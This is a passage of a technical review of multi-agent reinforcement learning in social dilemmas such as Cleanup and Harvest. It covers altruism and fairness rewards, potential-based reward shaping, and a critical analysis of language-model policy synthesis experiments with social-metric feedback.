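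Even agents with entirely compatible aims have to settle who does what. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that when there are several equilibria, players may fail to coordinate even if every one of them is best for the group. A group of altruists also faces this problem when sharing food, since each would prefer that someone else eat.

### Groups of altruists

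McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained such groups. They borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between self and others. They express an agent's situation as an angle, whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others get anything. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward falls in proportion to the distance between the target and the actual angle:

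Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. All agents had the same target in some populations, while the targets varied around an average in others. The table gives the mean total reward of a group, with equality (1 is perfectly equal) in brackets.

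| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All aiming for an equal share (45°) | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All altruists (90°) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The altruists earned a high total reward, but a few of them received most of it. By total reward alone, the altruists in HarvestPatch would have ranked best of all the populations. According to McKee and colleagues, most agents specialized in helping, while a few specialized in eating against their own preferences, because the helpers' social term improves only if somebody eats. They see this as a variant of the lazy agent problem.

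The agents that aimed for an equal share did very badly in Cleanup. One likely reason is that the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so agents that all earn almost nothing are as close to 45° as agents that all earn a lot. Once rewards are equal, the social term gives no agent a reason to clean. The weight w may also have suited these agents poorly, since the researchers chose it by testing populations of altruists. The equality scores in the first two rows for Cleanup mean little because total rewards were so close to zero.

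The mixed populations look like a good compromise, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much as the altruists. In one such population, the agents with higher targets cleaned more and left the orchard for the river while they could still see apples to pick. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple of a patch and kept further away from other agents. McKee and colleagues attribute the advantage of mixed populations to diversity, but they never trained a population in which every agent had a target of 75°. Part of the advantage may come from setting targets a little below pure altruism, which leaves every agent some reason to eat. They trained both mixed and uniform populations only at an average of 45°, where the mixed ones earned slightly more (764 against 666 in HarvestPatch and 6 against 1 in Cleanup). *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation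 Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) examines whether such diversity also prepares agents for partners they have never met.

### Altruism and fairness together

An altruist wants others to have more, and an inequity-averse agent wants them to have about the same. Wei and colleagues combined the two aims in one formula. For two agents, the utility is:

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

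The parameter α sets selfishness, so an agent with α = 1 cares only about itself. The exponent ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and as ρ falls, unequal outcomes lose value. In Cleanup the researchers used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, the agent's utility is 10 if both agents earn 10, 0.05 if it earns 20 and the other earns nothing, and 3.4 if the other earns 20 and it earns nothing. A weighted sum with the same α would give 10, 6 and 14, so an agent maximizing that sum would rather give everything away than split it equally.

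Powers like these don't work for negative numbers, so the researchers compute the utility of gains and losses separately and subtract one from the other. They also apply the formula to the rewards each agent collects after a given step, so that an action gets credit for what it leads to, whereas Hughes and colleagues compare past earnings.

Pairs of agents trained in a hard version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. Each method had ten runs of 50,000 episodes. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

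| Reward used in training | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total apples and fines per episode | Equality of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 120 | 0.34 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 180 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 140 | 0.60 |
| Altruism plus fairness | 9 of 10 | 310 | 0.77 |

Agents trained on the average reward spent almost as much time cleaning as those trained on the combined utility (28 per cent against 30), but one agent did all the cleaning and the pair got far fewer apples. When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs under the combined utility. A reliable beam presumably lets one agent keep the river clean alone, so there is less reason to share the job.

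Lowering α, which makes the agents more altruistic, increased the total amount of cleaning. But when α was very small, returns and labour became far less equal, much as they did among McKee and colleagues' altruists. Lowering ρ made returns and labour more equal and hardly changed how much the pair cleaned.

These results are encouraging, but they are on a small scale. Two agents can divide work in fewer ways than five or ten can, and the comparison in Harvest rests on a single random seed. Most of the effect there came from altruism, since returns were already nearly equal under every method. In a five-agent test in Harvest, even an extreme fairness setting did not stop the harvest from declining during training. The researchers also report that their agents rarely punish free riders and learn slowly, because another agent's reward is often unrelated to anything they did.

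### Keeping the two aims apart

All of these methods combine the aims before the learning algorithm receives them. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) keeps them separate for longer. Each agent learns to predict its own return and the group's average return, and computes a gradient for each. A gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. The learner therefore receives two numbers, but still makes a single change to its policy.

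If the angle between the two gradients is 90° or less, the method takes their weighted average. If the angle is larger, the gradients conflict, and the method follows the gradient of whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, the agent's own gradient is (2, 0) and the group's is (−1, 1). If the agent is earning less than the average, the method changes the policy in the direction (1, 1). This raises the agent's own return, and because the direction is at right angles to the group's gradient, a small step leaves the group's return roughly unchanged. If the agent is earning more than the average, the method follows the group's gradient, adjusted in the same way.

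Kim and Sycara tested groups of four in the SocialJax versions of Cleanup and Harvest, with two agents starting near the apples and two further away. In Cleanup, training on the group's reward again produced one agent that mostly cleaned and one that took most of the apples. The new method reached a similar average return with a Gini coefficient (lower is more equal) of 0.22, compared with 0.56 for group reward, and the worst-off agent did better than under any other method. In Harvest, the new method's Gini coefficient was 0.09, compared with 0.18 for group reward.

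Some of this gain doesn't depend on handling conflicts. A fixed weighted average of the two gradients had a Gini coefficient of 0.27 in Cleanup, fairly close to the new method's 0.22, and each result is an average over only four random seeds. The advantage was clearer in a two-agent game where 15 of the 16 coins have one agent's colour, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. The two can earn the same only if the favoured agent gives up coins. Group reward gave a Gini coefficient of 0.47, the weighted average 0.05 and the new method 0.01.

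The paper also proves that a small enough step never lowers an agent's own return or the group's average return, and that the two eventually become equal. The first proof considers a change in only one agent's policy, but in training the other agents change theirs at the same time, which can lower either return. The second result holds only if conflicts keep recurring, which Kim and Sycara say may not happen in practice, and it does not rule out both returns being low.

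Inequity aversion did poorly in their experiments. Agents trained with it failed to learn Cleanup, and in Harvest they had the lowest Gini coefficient of any method (0.087) but poor returns. Together with Wei and colleagues' results, this makes the 2018 success in Cleanup seem dependent on the details of the experiment. The three studies used different group sizes, learning algorithms and versions of the game, so their results don't directly contradict one another, but adding a guilt term clearly doesn't work for every learner.

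### Extra rewards that leave the game as it was

Adding to a reward is risky even for a single agent. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts the case of a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because of a badly chosen bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of:

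F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that the potential in Cleanup is the number of clean river tiles, and ignore discounting (γ = 1). Agents then gain a point whenever a tile becomes clean and lose one whenever a tile becomes dirty, so the extra rewards over an episode add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to zero, this total is minus the potential of the starting state, whatever the agents did. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A plain bonus of one point per cleaned tile can change the best policy, because agents could keep collecting it for cleaning without anyone eating an apple.

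Ng and colleagues also showed that this is the only kind of added reward that never makes a worse policy optimal, whatever the environment.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the guarantee to groups of learners. Groups usually have no single best policy, so they looked at Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the extra rewards shift all of an agent's returns by the same constant, so its best replies stay the same and so do the equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proved the converse, that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria of some game.

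But shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what they try early on. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small game for two agents. One agent first chooses between a safe path, with a reward of 9, and a risky path. On the risky path, each agent picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if not. Matching on either action is an equilibrium, and so is the safe path. Mismatching is not, because the agent that chose the risky path would do better to play safe.

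Without shaping, agents learned to match in 72 per cent of cases. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100 per cent, and after 2,000 episodes these agents were more likely to match than unshaped agents ever became. A potential that favoured mismatching lowered the figure to zero, but the agents took the safe path rather than learning to mismatch, because mismatching was still not an equilibrium. The researchers then tried ordinary bonuses, including 10 for entering the risky path and 30 for a mismatch. A mismatch now earned a reward of 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and a match only 20, and the agents learned to mismatch.

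Recent work applies the same guarantee to learned potentials. *MARS-RA* (2026) builds them from estimates of how much each agent contributes, and relies on a later proof that the equilibria stay the same even if the potential changes during training. *ARMS* (2026) proves a related result, that in environments without chance events, rewards that rank outcomes in the same order lead to the same equilibria. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, asked language models which of two states was closer to the goal, trained a scoring function on the answers and used it as the potential. When the answers contradict one another, the two states get closer scores, so unreliable advice mostly has no effect. Lin's multi-agent tests used tasks in which all agents share a goal, so they don't show whether the approach helps in a dilemma.

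The guarantee also limits what shaping can do in social dilemmas. In the five-player river game, a selfish player earns more by idling whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to idle, and no potential can change that. Shaping can help more in a game like the open version of Harvest in SocialJax, where cooperating earned more reward than defecting if everyone else cooperated. If the policies in that comparison are representative, cooperation by everyone is already an equilibrium there, and the agents only need help to find it. The same applies to the repeated prisoner's dilemma when agents can base their cooperation on what the other did before. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment by Babes and colleagues in which one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a better outcome for both.

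To remove a bad equilibrium, a designer has to change the agents' objective, as altruism does when its weight is high enough. The new objective has its own optima, and some of them may be bad by any ordinary standard. Hughes and colleagues gave an example with a game for two agents in separate rooms, one of which starts with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent can press a button that destroys all the apples its neighbour has not yet eaten, but it gains no apples by doing so. Selfish agents never pressed the button, but envious agents did.

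## Showing the metrics to a language model that writes the policy

A designer can also leave the reward as it is and show the social metrics to a language model that revises the agents' behaviour. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego tried this in Cleanup and Gathering with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper first came out in March 2026 as *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, and some later work cites it under that title.

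In Cleanup, both models wrote higher-earning programs when shown the metrics. But each result comes from three runs, and when Gallego ran the metrics version again for a paper in May, that version did much worse.

### From prompt to program

Each run of this method, called policy synthesis, goes through the following loop three times:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes a Python function. The function takes the current state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next action.
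2. Software scans the code for forbidden operations, such as opening files or using the network, and runs it briefly to see whether it crashes. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. All ten agents run the same program in five episodes of 1,000 steps, each with a different random seed.
4. The software averages the results and puts them, together with the program's code, into the next prompt.

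The language model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to appear in the code. Once written, the program plays without calling the model again.

A fixed part of the prompt explains the rules, including the penalty for firing each beam, and calls the game a "Sequential Social Dilemma". It also lists the variables the program can read. These cover the whole map, including the position of every agent, apple and patch of waste, whereas reinforcement learners in these games usually see only the squares around them. The prompt supplies some ready-made functions, such as one that finds a path to the nearest apple, and a short working program as an example. The example walks to the nearest apple and never cleans or fires a beam, so in Cleanup the model starts from a program that free rides.

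### Two prompts with the same instruction

The first prompt of a run is identical in both versions, because there are no results to report yet. The later prompts compare as follows:

| Part of the prompt | Scalar version | Rich version |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, readable variables, helper functions | yes | yes |
| Code of the current program | yes | yes |
| Mean reward per agent | yes | yes |
| Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace | no | scores and short definitions |
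| Instruction | maximize reward per agent | maximize reward per agent |

Both versions also state that all agents will run the model's "exact same code simultaneously". Neither includes an instruction to pursue fairness, peace or a lasting supply of apples, so the metrics can help only through what the model infers from them.

The rich version adds less information than it appears to in the table. With ten agents and 1,000 steps, an efficiency of 2.75 is equivalent to a mean reward of 275, so the only new metrics are equality, sustainability and peace.

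### Scores in Cleanup and Gathering

In Cleanup, Gemini's programs had a mean efficiency of 1.79 with scalar feedback and 2.75 with rich feedback, a gain of 54 per cent, or 96 points per agent in each episode. Claude's programs had a mean efficiency of 1.14 with scalar feedback and 1.37 with rich feedback, a gain of 20 per cent, or 23 points per agent. In Gathering, there was almost no difference between the two types of feedback.

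Gallego reports that rich feedback also matched or beat scalar feedback on equality and sustainability. The abstract extends this to "all metrics", but the results table omits the peace metric, which the rich prompt includes. The equality and efficiency results are also linked, because the equality score tends to rise with the group's total even when the gaps between agents stay the same.

Gathering left little room for better feedback to improve results. The map has about 120 places where apples grow, and each produces a new apple 25 steps after an agent picks the previous one. The map can therefore supply at most about 120/25 = 4.8 apples per step, and the best efficiency in the study was already 4.59. Cleanup is the more informative test for this reason.

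Gallego also compared the language models' programs with three baselines. The simplest was a hand-written program that does the same as the example in the prompt.

The next was the Q-learner mentioned earlier. All agents share its table, which covers 11,664 situations in Cleanup, described by hand-picked features such as the direction of the nearest apple and the amount of waste in the river. Its reward combined half the agent's own reward with half the group's average, plus a penalty for firing the beam and a bonus for cleaning. It still finished Cleanup with an efficiency of −0.16. But it trained for only 1,000 episodes, compared with 50,000 in Wei and colleagues' experiments, so the result is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve in the game.

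The strongest baseline was GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), an automatic prompt optimizer. In GEPA, a language model rewrites the standing instructions rather than the program, and another model call produces the program from those instructions. In the March study, Gemini did both, with three rounds of rewriting and five seeds per candidate to match the main method's budget. Gallego gave it only the reward, withholding the metric definitions to avoid leaking information. GEPA therefore differs from the rich version in both what the model revises and what feedback it receives, so the scalar version is the fairer comparison.

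Gallego gave GEPA a larger budget in the May paper, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*. When optimizing for efficiency in Cleanup, GEPA averaged 1.34 with Gemini and 1.04 with Claude. Both averages are below the scalar version's scores in March, so revising the code directly seems to work at least as well as revising the instructions, although GEPA had only two runs with each model.

### Territories, combat and cleaning teams

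Gallego published excerpts from the best programs of representative runs. The Gathering program written with rich feedback divides the map into territories by assigning each square to the agent that can reach it in the fewest steps. It does this by searching outwards from all the agents at once, one square at a time. Each agent goes to the nearest apple in its own territory, or waits where one will regrow if there is none, and never fires the beam.

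The program written with scalar feedback divides the map into ten vertical strips, one for each agent, but it also contains combat rules, and because all ten agents run the same code, they attack each other. An agent fires whenever the shot would remove a rival from play, turns to line up such a shot, chases wounded rivals up to eight squares away and shoots first at anyone within two squares. It runs away if one more hit would remove it from play.

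Gallego attributes the peaceful program's higher reward to its flexible territories and the steps it saves by not fighting. Yet average efficiency in Gathering was almost the same under the two kinds of feedback, so the combat code can't have lowered efficiency much across all the runs. Perhaps the other scalar runs produced more peaceful programs, or agents in separate strips rarely met. The missing peace scores would help to test these explanations.

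In Cleanup, the program written with scalar feedback allows only four of the ten agents to clean. Agent 0 starts when waste covers more than 15 per cent of the river, agent 5 at 20 per cent, agent 1 at 40 and agent 6 at 45. Each cleaner picks the best direction to shoot from wherever it is standing. The program written with rich feedback sends more cleaners as pollution gets worse, and each cleaner first walks to a nearby square from which one shot removes as much waste as possible.

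Gallego describes the scalar program's cleaning roles as fixed, but its cleaning team also grows with pollution, from two agents at 30 per cent to four above 45 per cent. It differs from the rich-feedback program's team in being capped at four. The rich-feedback program's better aiming is an ordinary engineering improvement that none of the four metrics measures directly. An agent loses a point for each shot, so a program that clears more waste per shot scores higher however it divides the work. Since the policies are programs, a researcher could give the scalar program the better aiming routine and measure how much the gap narrows.

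### Three runs and a rerun

With three runs in each condition, there are 20 ways to split the six scores into two groups of three. If every rich run had beaten every scalar run, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The score ranges overlap, so chance would produce a ranking at least as favourable to rich feedback one time in ten or more often. Both models moved in the same direction, which slightly strengthens the evidence.

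The May paper provides a second measurement. Gallego had an AI agent improve the policy-writing system, with the unmodified rich version as the starting point. Its efficiency in Cleanup was much lower than in March:

| | Scalar, March | Rich, March | Rich, May | Best run in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 1.93 | 2.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.56 |

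The main settings match. Both studies used ten agents, three iterations, five seeds and the same beam costs, and the May paper lists a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens for both the March pipeline and its own baseline. The May study scored the finished programs on held-out seeds, meaning episodes not used in the feedback. That probably explains little of the drop, because a model that sees only averages, and only a few times, has little chance to tailor its program to particular episodes.

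Gemini's March and May averages for rich feedback differ by 0.82, almost as much as the 0.96 gap between rich and scalar feedback in March. Claude's differ by 0.51, more than twice its March gain of 0.23. Weighting the two averages equally gives Gemini 2.34, still well above its scalar score, and Claude about 1.12, slightly below its scalar score. It remains plausible that rich feedback helps Gemini, but the data no longer show an advantage for either version with Claude.

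Gallego did not rerun the scalar version in May. Its scores might have dropped too, in which case the gain could be real but start from a lower level. The May averages also come from very few runs, since the paper's log lists only seven evaluations of the unmodified system across both games and both models.

Other results in the May paper also show how noisy these experiments are. With five seeds, identical settings gave the worst-off agent 295 points on one set of seeds and 100 on another, so the AI agent raised the number of seeds to 12. In Gathering, now with four agents instead of ten, the unmodified system with Claude had an efficiency of 0.03, or about 30 apples collected by the whole group in 1,000 steps. The improved system reached 2.52 with the same model. One or two broken programs can greatly lower an average of three runs.

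The rerun also shows that displaying an equality score does not by itself produce equality. In Cleanup, equality averaged 0.17 with Gemini, where the worst-off agent lost 159 points, and −0.02 with Claude, where the worst-off agent lost 151. This fits the instruction, which was only to increase reward per agent.

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison by early December 2026. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) cites it and also uses Cleanup and a version of Harvest, but trains small language models to act as policies instead of having a model write them. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) write that the four metrics produced "significantly more cooperative behaviour". Three runs per condition with overlapping results don't support "significantly". Ng and Shen also describe the agents as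 receiving the metrics, but only the model that writes the agents' program receives them.

### Scores, definitions or just more text

Even if the gain were reliable, its cause would be unclear. The rich prompt adds definitions as well as scores, and the definitions may act as hints. The definition of equality might prompt a model to share out the work whatever the score is, and mentioning peace might discourage it from writing combat code. Gallego prefers another explanation, feedback aliasing, in which different failures give the same reward and the metrics help the model tell them apart. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no run showed the model the definitions alone, false scores, or one metric at a time.

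Other experiments support the broader idea that models write better programs when they get detailed feedback. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), agents wrote programs for competitive games and received either detailed replays or only a report of whether the program had won. With the same budget, replays led to a higher Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, in all three games. But replays show individual decisions and their consequences, whereas Gallego's metrics are four averages over whole episodes.

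The form of the feedback matters as well as the amount. *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026) compared giving the model a written analysis of recorded play with giving it the full table of recorded steps. Both led to high returns, whereas returns collapsed in a control where the model revised its policy without seeing any results. With the full table, the return fell to 415 at the second revision, while with the analysis it stayed above 839. The analysis also needed about a quarter as many input tokens. These returns come from a single sequence of revisions, so the drop to 415 may be due to chance.

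Longer reports also sometimes did harm in the May study. When the AI agent improving the system added detailed figures for each player, the model writing the programs occasionally overcorrected. Gallego attributes four of the 46 rejected changes to this "feedback overload" and another eight to prompts with too many strategic hints or overly restrictive examples.

The best-controlled test so far uses a single-player survival game in which the player gathers resources, fights monsters and descends through eight levels. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) had coding agents improve a program that plays this game. During the first ten rounds, the agents worked from whole-episode results, and the program reached the last level in 0.29 per cent of 2,048 test worlds. Later rounds used more specific feedback, beginning with success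 rates for each level, and the figure eventually rose to 50.49 per cent.

That rise could reflect more rounds of work. So Gallego restarted the search from the end of round ten with the same budget, but told the agent only the final goal. The agent came up with success rates for each level itself, but its program reached the last level in 1.46 per cent of worlds, compared with 4.74 per cent for the round in which Gallego had prescribed them. A similar control later in the search reached 21.78 per cent, compared with 28.08 per cent.

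The March study has no controls of this kind. The Craftax result also suggests that the benefit of providing metrics depends on what information the model can get on its own. A coding agent with access to the simulator can calculate its own metrics, while the models in the March study saw only what the loop sent back.

### One program for ten agents

Because one program controls all ten agents, the instruction to maximize reward per agent amounts to maximizing the group's total. In the five-player river game from the introduction, players are tempted to idle only when each chooses for itself. A single program that controls all five does best by making them all clean, for a total of 30.

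In Cleanup, the best program has to solve a scheduling problem by deciding how many agents should clean, which ones and where. In the May paper, Gallego acknowledges this and calls the resulting cooperation "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". The closest parallel in reinforcement learning is training on a common reward, so comparing these programs with independent selfish learners would unfairly favor the language models.

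If the model doesn't account for the shared code, it can write a program that still behaves as if there were a dilemma. In Gathering, for example, the combat system makes each agent treat the others as rivals, although they all work toward the same total. Metrics may help a model detect this kind of mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether they would keep a model from defecting when it stood to gain.

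In the May rerun, the worst-off agent in Gemini's programs lost 159 points on average. If each agent had a different owner, that agent's owner could do better by switching to the example program, which only picks apples and can't finish below zero unless another agent fires at it. To test cooperation under that incentive to switch, a researcher would have to ask for a separate program for each agent, with that agent's own return as the objective, and run the experiment with both kinds of feedback.

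In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write programs that play the card game Hanabi with independently generated partner programs. Hanabi players share a single score, so a program has to work with unfamiliar partners but can't gain anything by exploiting them.

### What a repeat would need

Because the first prompt is the same in both versions, a researcher can generate one initial program, copy it, and revise one copy with scalar feedback and the other with rich feedback. This removes the luck of the first draft from the comparison. The same initial program can also go through several further conditions:

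- the definitions without any scores, to test whether the wording is enough;
- the scores without definitions;
- the definitions with scores from an unrelated program, which should remove any benefit that depends on accurate values;
- equality, sustainability and peace one at a time;
- plain facts about the game, such as the average amount of waste and the number of cleaning shots, to see whether social metrics have any special value;
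- a request to improve the code with no results at all.

The researcher should decide in advance which iteration's program to report, because further revision can spoil a good program. In the May study, Gallego attributed 11 of the 46 rejected changes to this problem, typically after the AI agent had raised the number of iterations to four or five. Using new seeds for the final scoring would rule out programs that happen to suit the episodes used for feedback. Publishing all four metrics and each agent's return for every run would let readers see how much the results vary.

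The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages is 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² runs per condition, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the standard deviation is 0.8, about the distance between Gemini's average and best runs in May, detecting a difference of 0.96 takes about 11 runs per condition. Detecting Claude's difference of 0.23 would take more than 190. One run of the whole loop in Cleanup took Gemini about 14 minutes in some of the May experiments, so the basic comparison with that model would take roughly five hours, and each extra condition would add another two and a half.

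## When extra signals tell the learner something the reward does not

Two Cleanup programs can earn the same reward and need opposite changes. One may assign too few agents to clean, so the river stays dirty and few apples grow, while the other assigns so many that hardly any are left to pick the ripe apples. The reward alone gives a model no basis for choosing whether to add cleaners or remove them. Gallego calls this problem feedback aliasing and uses it to explain why social metrics seemed to help in Cleanup but made little difference in Gathering.

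The argument is sound in principle, and a small worked example shows how it could work. Its weaknesses are that the model in Gallego's experiment had other clues and that an equality score can mislead the learner. Outside social dilemmas, richer feedback has often sped up learning. For models that write programs, however, the largest gains came from detailed records of what happened, and short summaries helped little.

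### Three cleaners or seven

The argument needs five premises:

1. Reward rises with the number of cleaners up to some middle number and then falls.
2. A program with too few cleaners can therefore earn as much as one with too many.
3. The model has no other way of knowing which kind of program it has.
4. The social metrics differ between the two.
5. The model understands the difference and changes the program accordingly.

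Gallego gives reasons for the shape of the reward curve and for the difference in the metrics. Too little cleaning should lower sustainability, because pollution stops apples from growing. Too much cleaning should lower equality, because the cleaners give up reward to clean while a few harvesters take all the apples. The paper implicitly assumes that the model has no other clue and interprets the metrics correctly.

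Suppose that ten agents play a simplified Cleanup in which n of them clean and the rest harvest. Each cleaner makes 80 apples grow and pays 15 points for using the beam. Each harvester can pick at most 100 apples, and the harvesters share the apples equally. The group's total return is then:

min(80n, 100(10 − n)) − 15n

The first term in the brackets is the number of apples that grow, and the second is the number that the harvesters have time to pick.

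| Cleaners | Apples eaten | Total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 65 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 160 | 130 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 240 | 195 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 320 | 260 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 400 | 325 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 400 | 310 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 300 | 195 | −0.24 |
| 8 | 200 | 80 | −1.30 |

Five cleaners are best. Three and seven both give 195, so a model that sees only this total cannot tell them apart.

Equality is higher with three cleaners than with seven. With three, each harvester gets about 34 apples and each cleaner finishes at −15, a gap of about 49 points. There are 21 pairs of a cleaner and a harvester, so the double sum in the equality formula is 2 × 21 × 49.3, or about 2,070. The divisor is 2 × 10 × 195 = 3,900, so equality is 1 − 2,070/3,900, or about 0.47. With seven cleaners, each harvester gets 100 apples, the gap grows to 115, and equality falls to −0.24.

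To use these scores, however, the model needs a rough estimate of equality at the best number of cleaners. The actual value is 0.27, which is lower than with three cleaners. A model that used 1.0 as its target would go from three cleaners to two, which would raise equality to 0.57 but lose the group 65 points. Starting from seven, it would correctly reduce the number of cleaners at first, but would then continue below five.

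If the agents take turns, the two cases become indistinguishable again. When all ten share the cleaning and harvesting evenly, each finishes with 19.5 points whether three or seven are cleaning at any moment, and equality is 1 either way. To tell the cases apart, the model would need the river's pollution level or the number of unpicked apples as input. With three cleaners, the river is dirty and the harvesters pick every apple that grows, whereas with seven, 560 apples grow and the harvesters have time to pick only 300. Pollution and the number of unpicked apples are not social metrics, and both distinguish the cases however the agents divide the labour.

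### Other causes and other clues

Low equality can also have causes unrelated to the number of cleaners. Suppose three agents clean but the harvesters no longer share equally. Two of them take 100 apples each, a third takes the other 40 and four get nothing. The total is still 195, but equality falls from 0.47 to −0.08, lower than in the group with six cleaners. A model that attributed the low equality to too much cleaning would remove cleaners from a group that needs two more. With nine cleaners, the group's total is negative, so the equality score of 3.96 is meaningless.

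A list of the ten returns would distinguish an uneven harvest (two agents with 100 points, one with 40, four with nothing and three at −15) from too much cleaning (three agents with 100 and seven at −15). Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, describe a related problem in games where all agents share a goal. If one agent helps the team and another hinders it in the same step, a language model that judges the step as a whole may treat the two as cancelling out. The researchers had the model judge each agent separately and used its answers to train individual rewards. Agents learned faster and earned more with these rewards than with handwritten individual rewards.

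The premise that the model has no other clue is doubtful in Gallego's experiment, because both prompts contain the current program's code. A model can read in the code that, for example, at most four agents ever clean. It still doesn't know the best number, but it can try five and see how the reward changes.

Both prompts also list the mean reward from every earlier round, but they include only the latest program. Suppose the current program has four cleaners and a total of 260, and the previous one scored 195. The previous program could have had three cleaners or seven, so the improvement alone doesn't show whether to add or remove cleaners. If the prompt also included the old code, and that code used three cleaners, the comparison would suggest that the fourth had added 65 points and that a fifth was worth trying. Including old programs with their scores might therefore remove much of the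 ambiguity without any social metric.

Researchers disagree about how well language models learn from such scores. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. When the prompt included the model's earlier attempts and their scores, it solved 90 per cent of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 47 and 44 per cent with two established methods in which the model writes criticism of its own attempts. Performance also dropped when the researchers removed the reward.

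This comparison is too narrow to show that numbers are better feedback than words in general. GPT-4.1 scored each of the four steps in a solution, so the scores could show where a solution had gone wrong. The written criticism came from the same model and contained no outside facts.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They showed six models five earlier attempts at each of a set of programming problems, with the true rewards, with high and low rewards swapped, or with random rewards. In 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, attempts with true rewards led to better results than no attempts. In only 14 of those 147 did the true rewards also lead to better results than both the swapped and the random ones. The models mostly imitated the attempts they saw, including bad ones.

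Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-sized models, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may well make better use of a score. If their result does carry over to policy synthesis, it gives reasons both for and against Gallego's explanation, because a model that doesn't use the reward has a greater need for extra help but may not use an equality score either.

### How to test the explanation

The most direct test would use pairs of programs that earn the same reward, one with too few cleaners and one with too many. A researcher would ask the model to revise each program many times and count how often the model changes the number of cleaners in the right direction.

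If Gallego is right, the model should often choose wrongly when it is given only the reward and usually choose correctly when it is also given the metrics. The explanation fails for any model that does equally well without the metrics. The reward would still be ambiguous on its own, but the code and the rules of the game would have been enough to resolve the ambiguity.

The researcher could then swap the equality scores, so that the program with three cleaners is labeled −0.24 and the one with seven is labeled 0.47. A model that relies on equality should now make the wrong change. If it still makes the right one, it was not relying on the scores.

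If the players rotate the work, seeing the equality score should no longer help the learner, but seeing the pollution level still should. If equality scores of 1 still help, something else about the longer prompt must be responsible, perhaps the definitions.

If this explanation is right, metrics should also help less as the number of revisions grows. When a model goes from three cleaners to two, its total falls from 195 to 130, and it can then reverse the change. The mistake uses up one revision, which matters a lot in runs as short as Gallego's but would hardly matter in a run of fifty. Noise in the scores would make the advantage of metrics last longer, because the model might need several tries to detect that a change had made things worse.

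Gathering is a poor test of this explanation. Gallego argues that the game has no alias because its only problem is overlapping territories. But two programs can score equally badly for different reasons, one because the agents fight and the other because they crowd around the same apples, and the peace metric would distinguish them. Claude's programs had room to improve, and the metrics barely raised their average efficiency, which fits the explanation. However, efficiency in the three runs with metrics ranged from 1.60 to 4.58, so the average is weak evidence.

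### Whether one number can be enough

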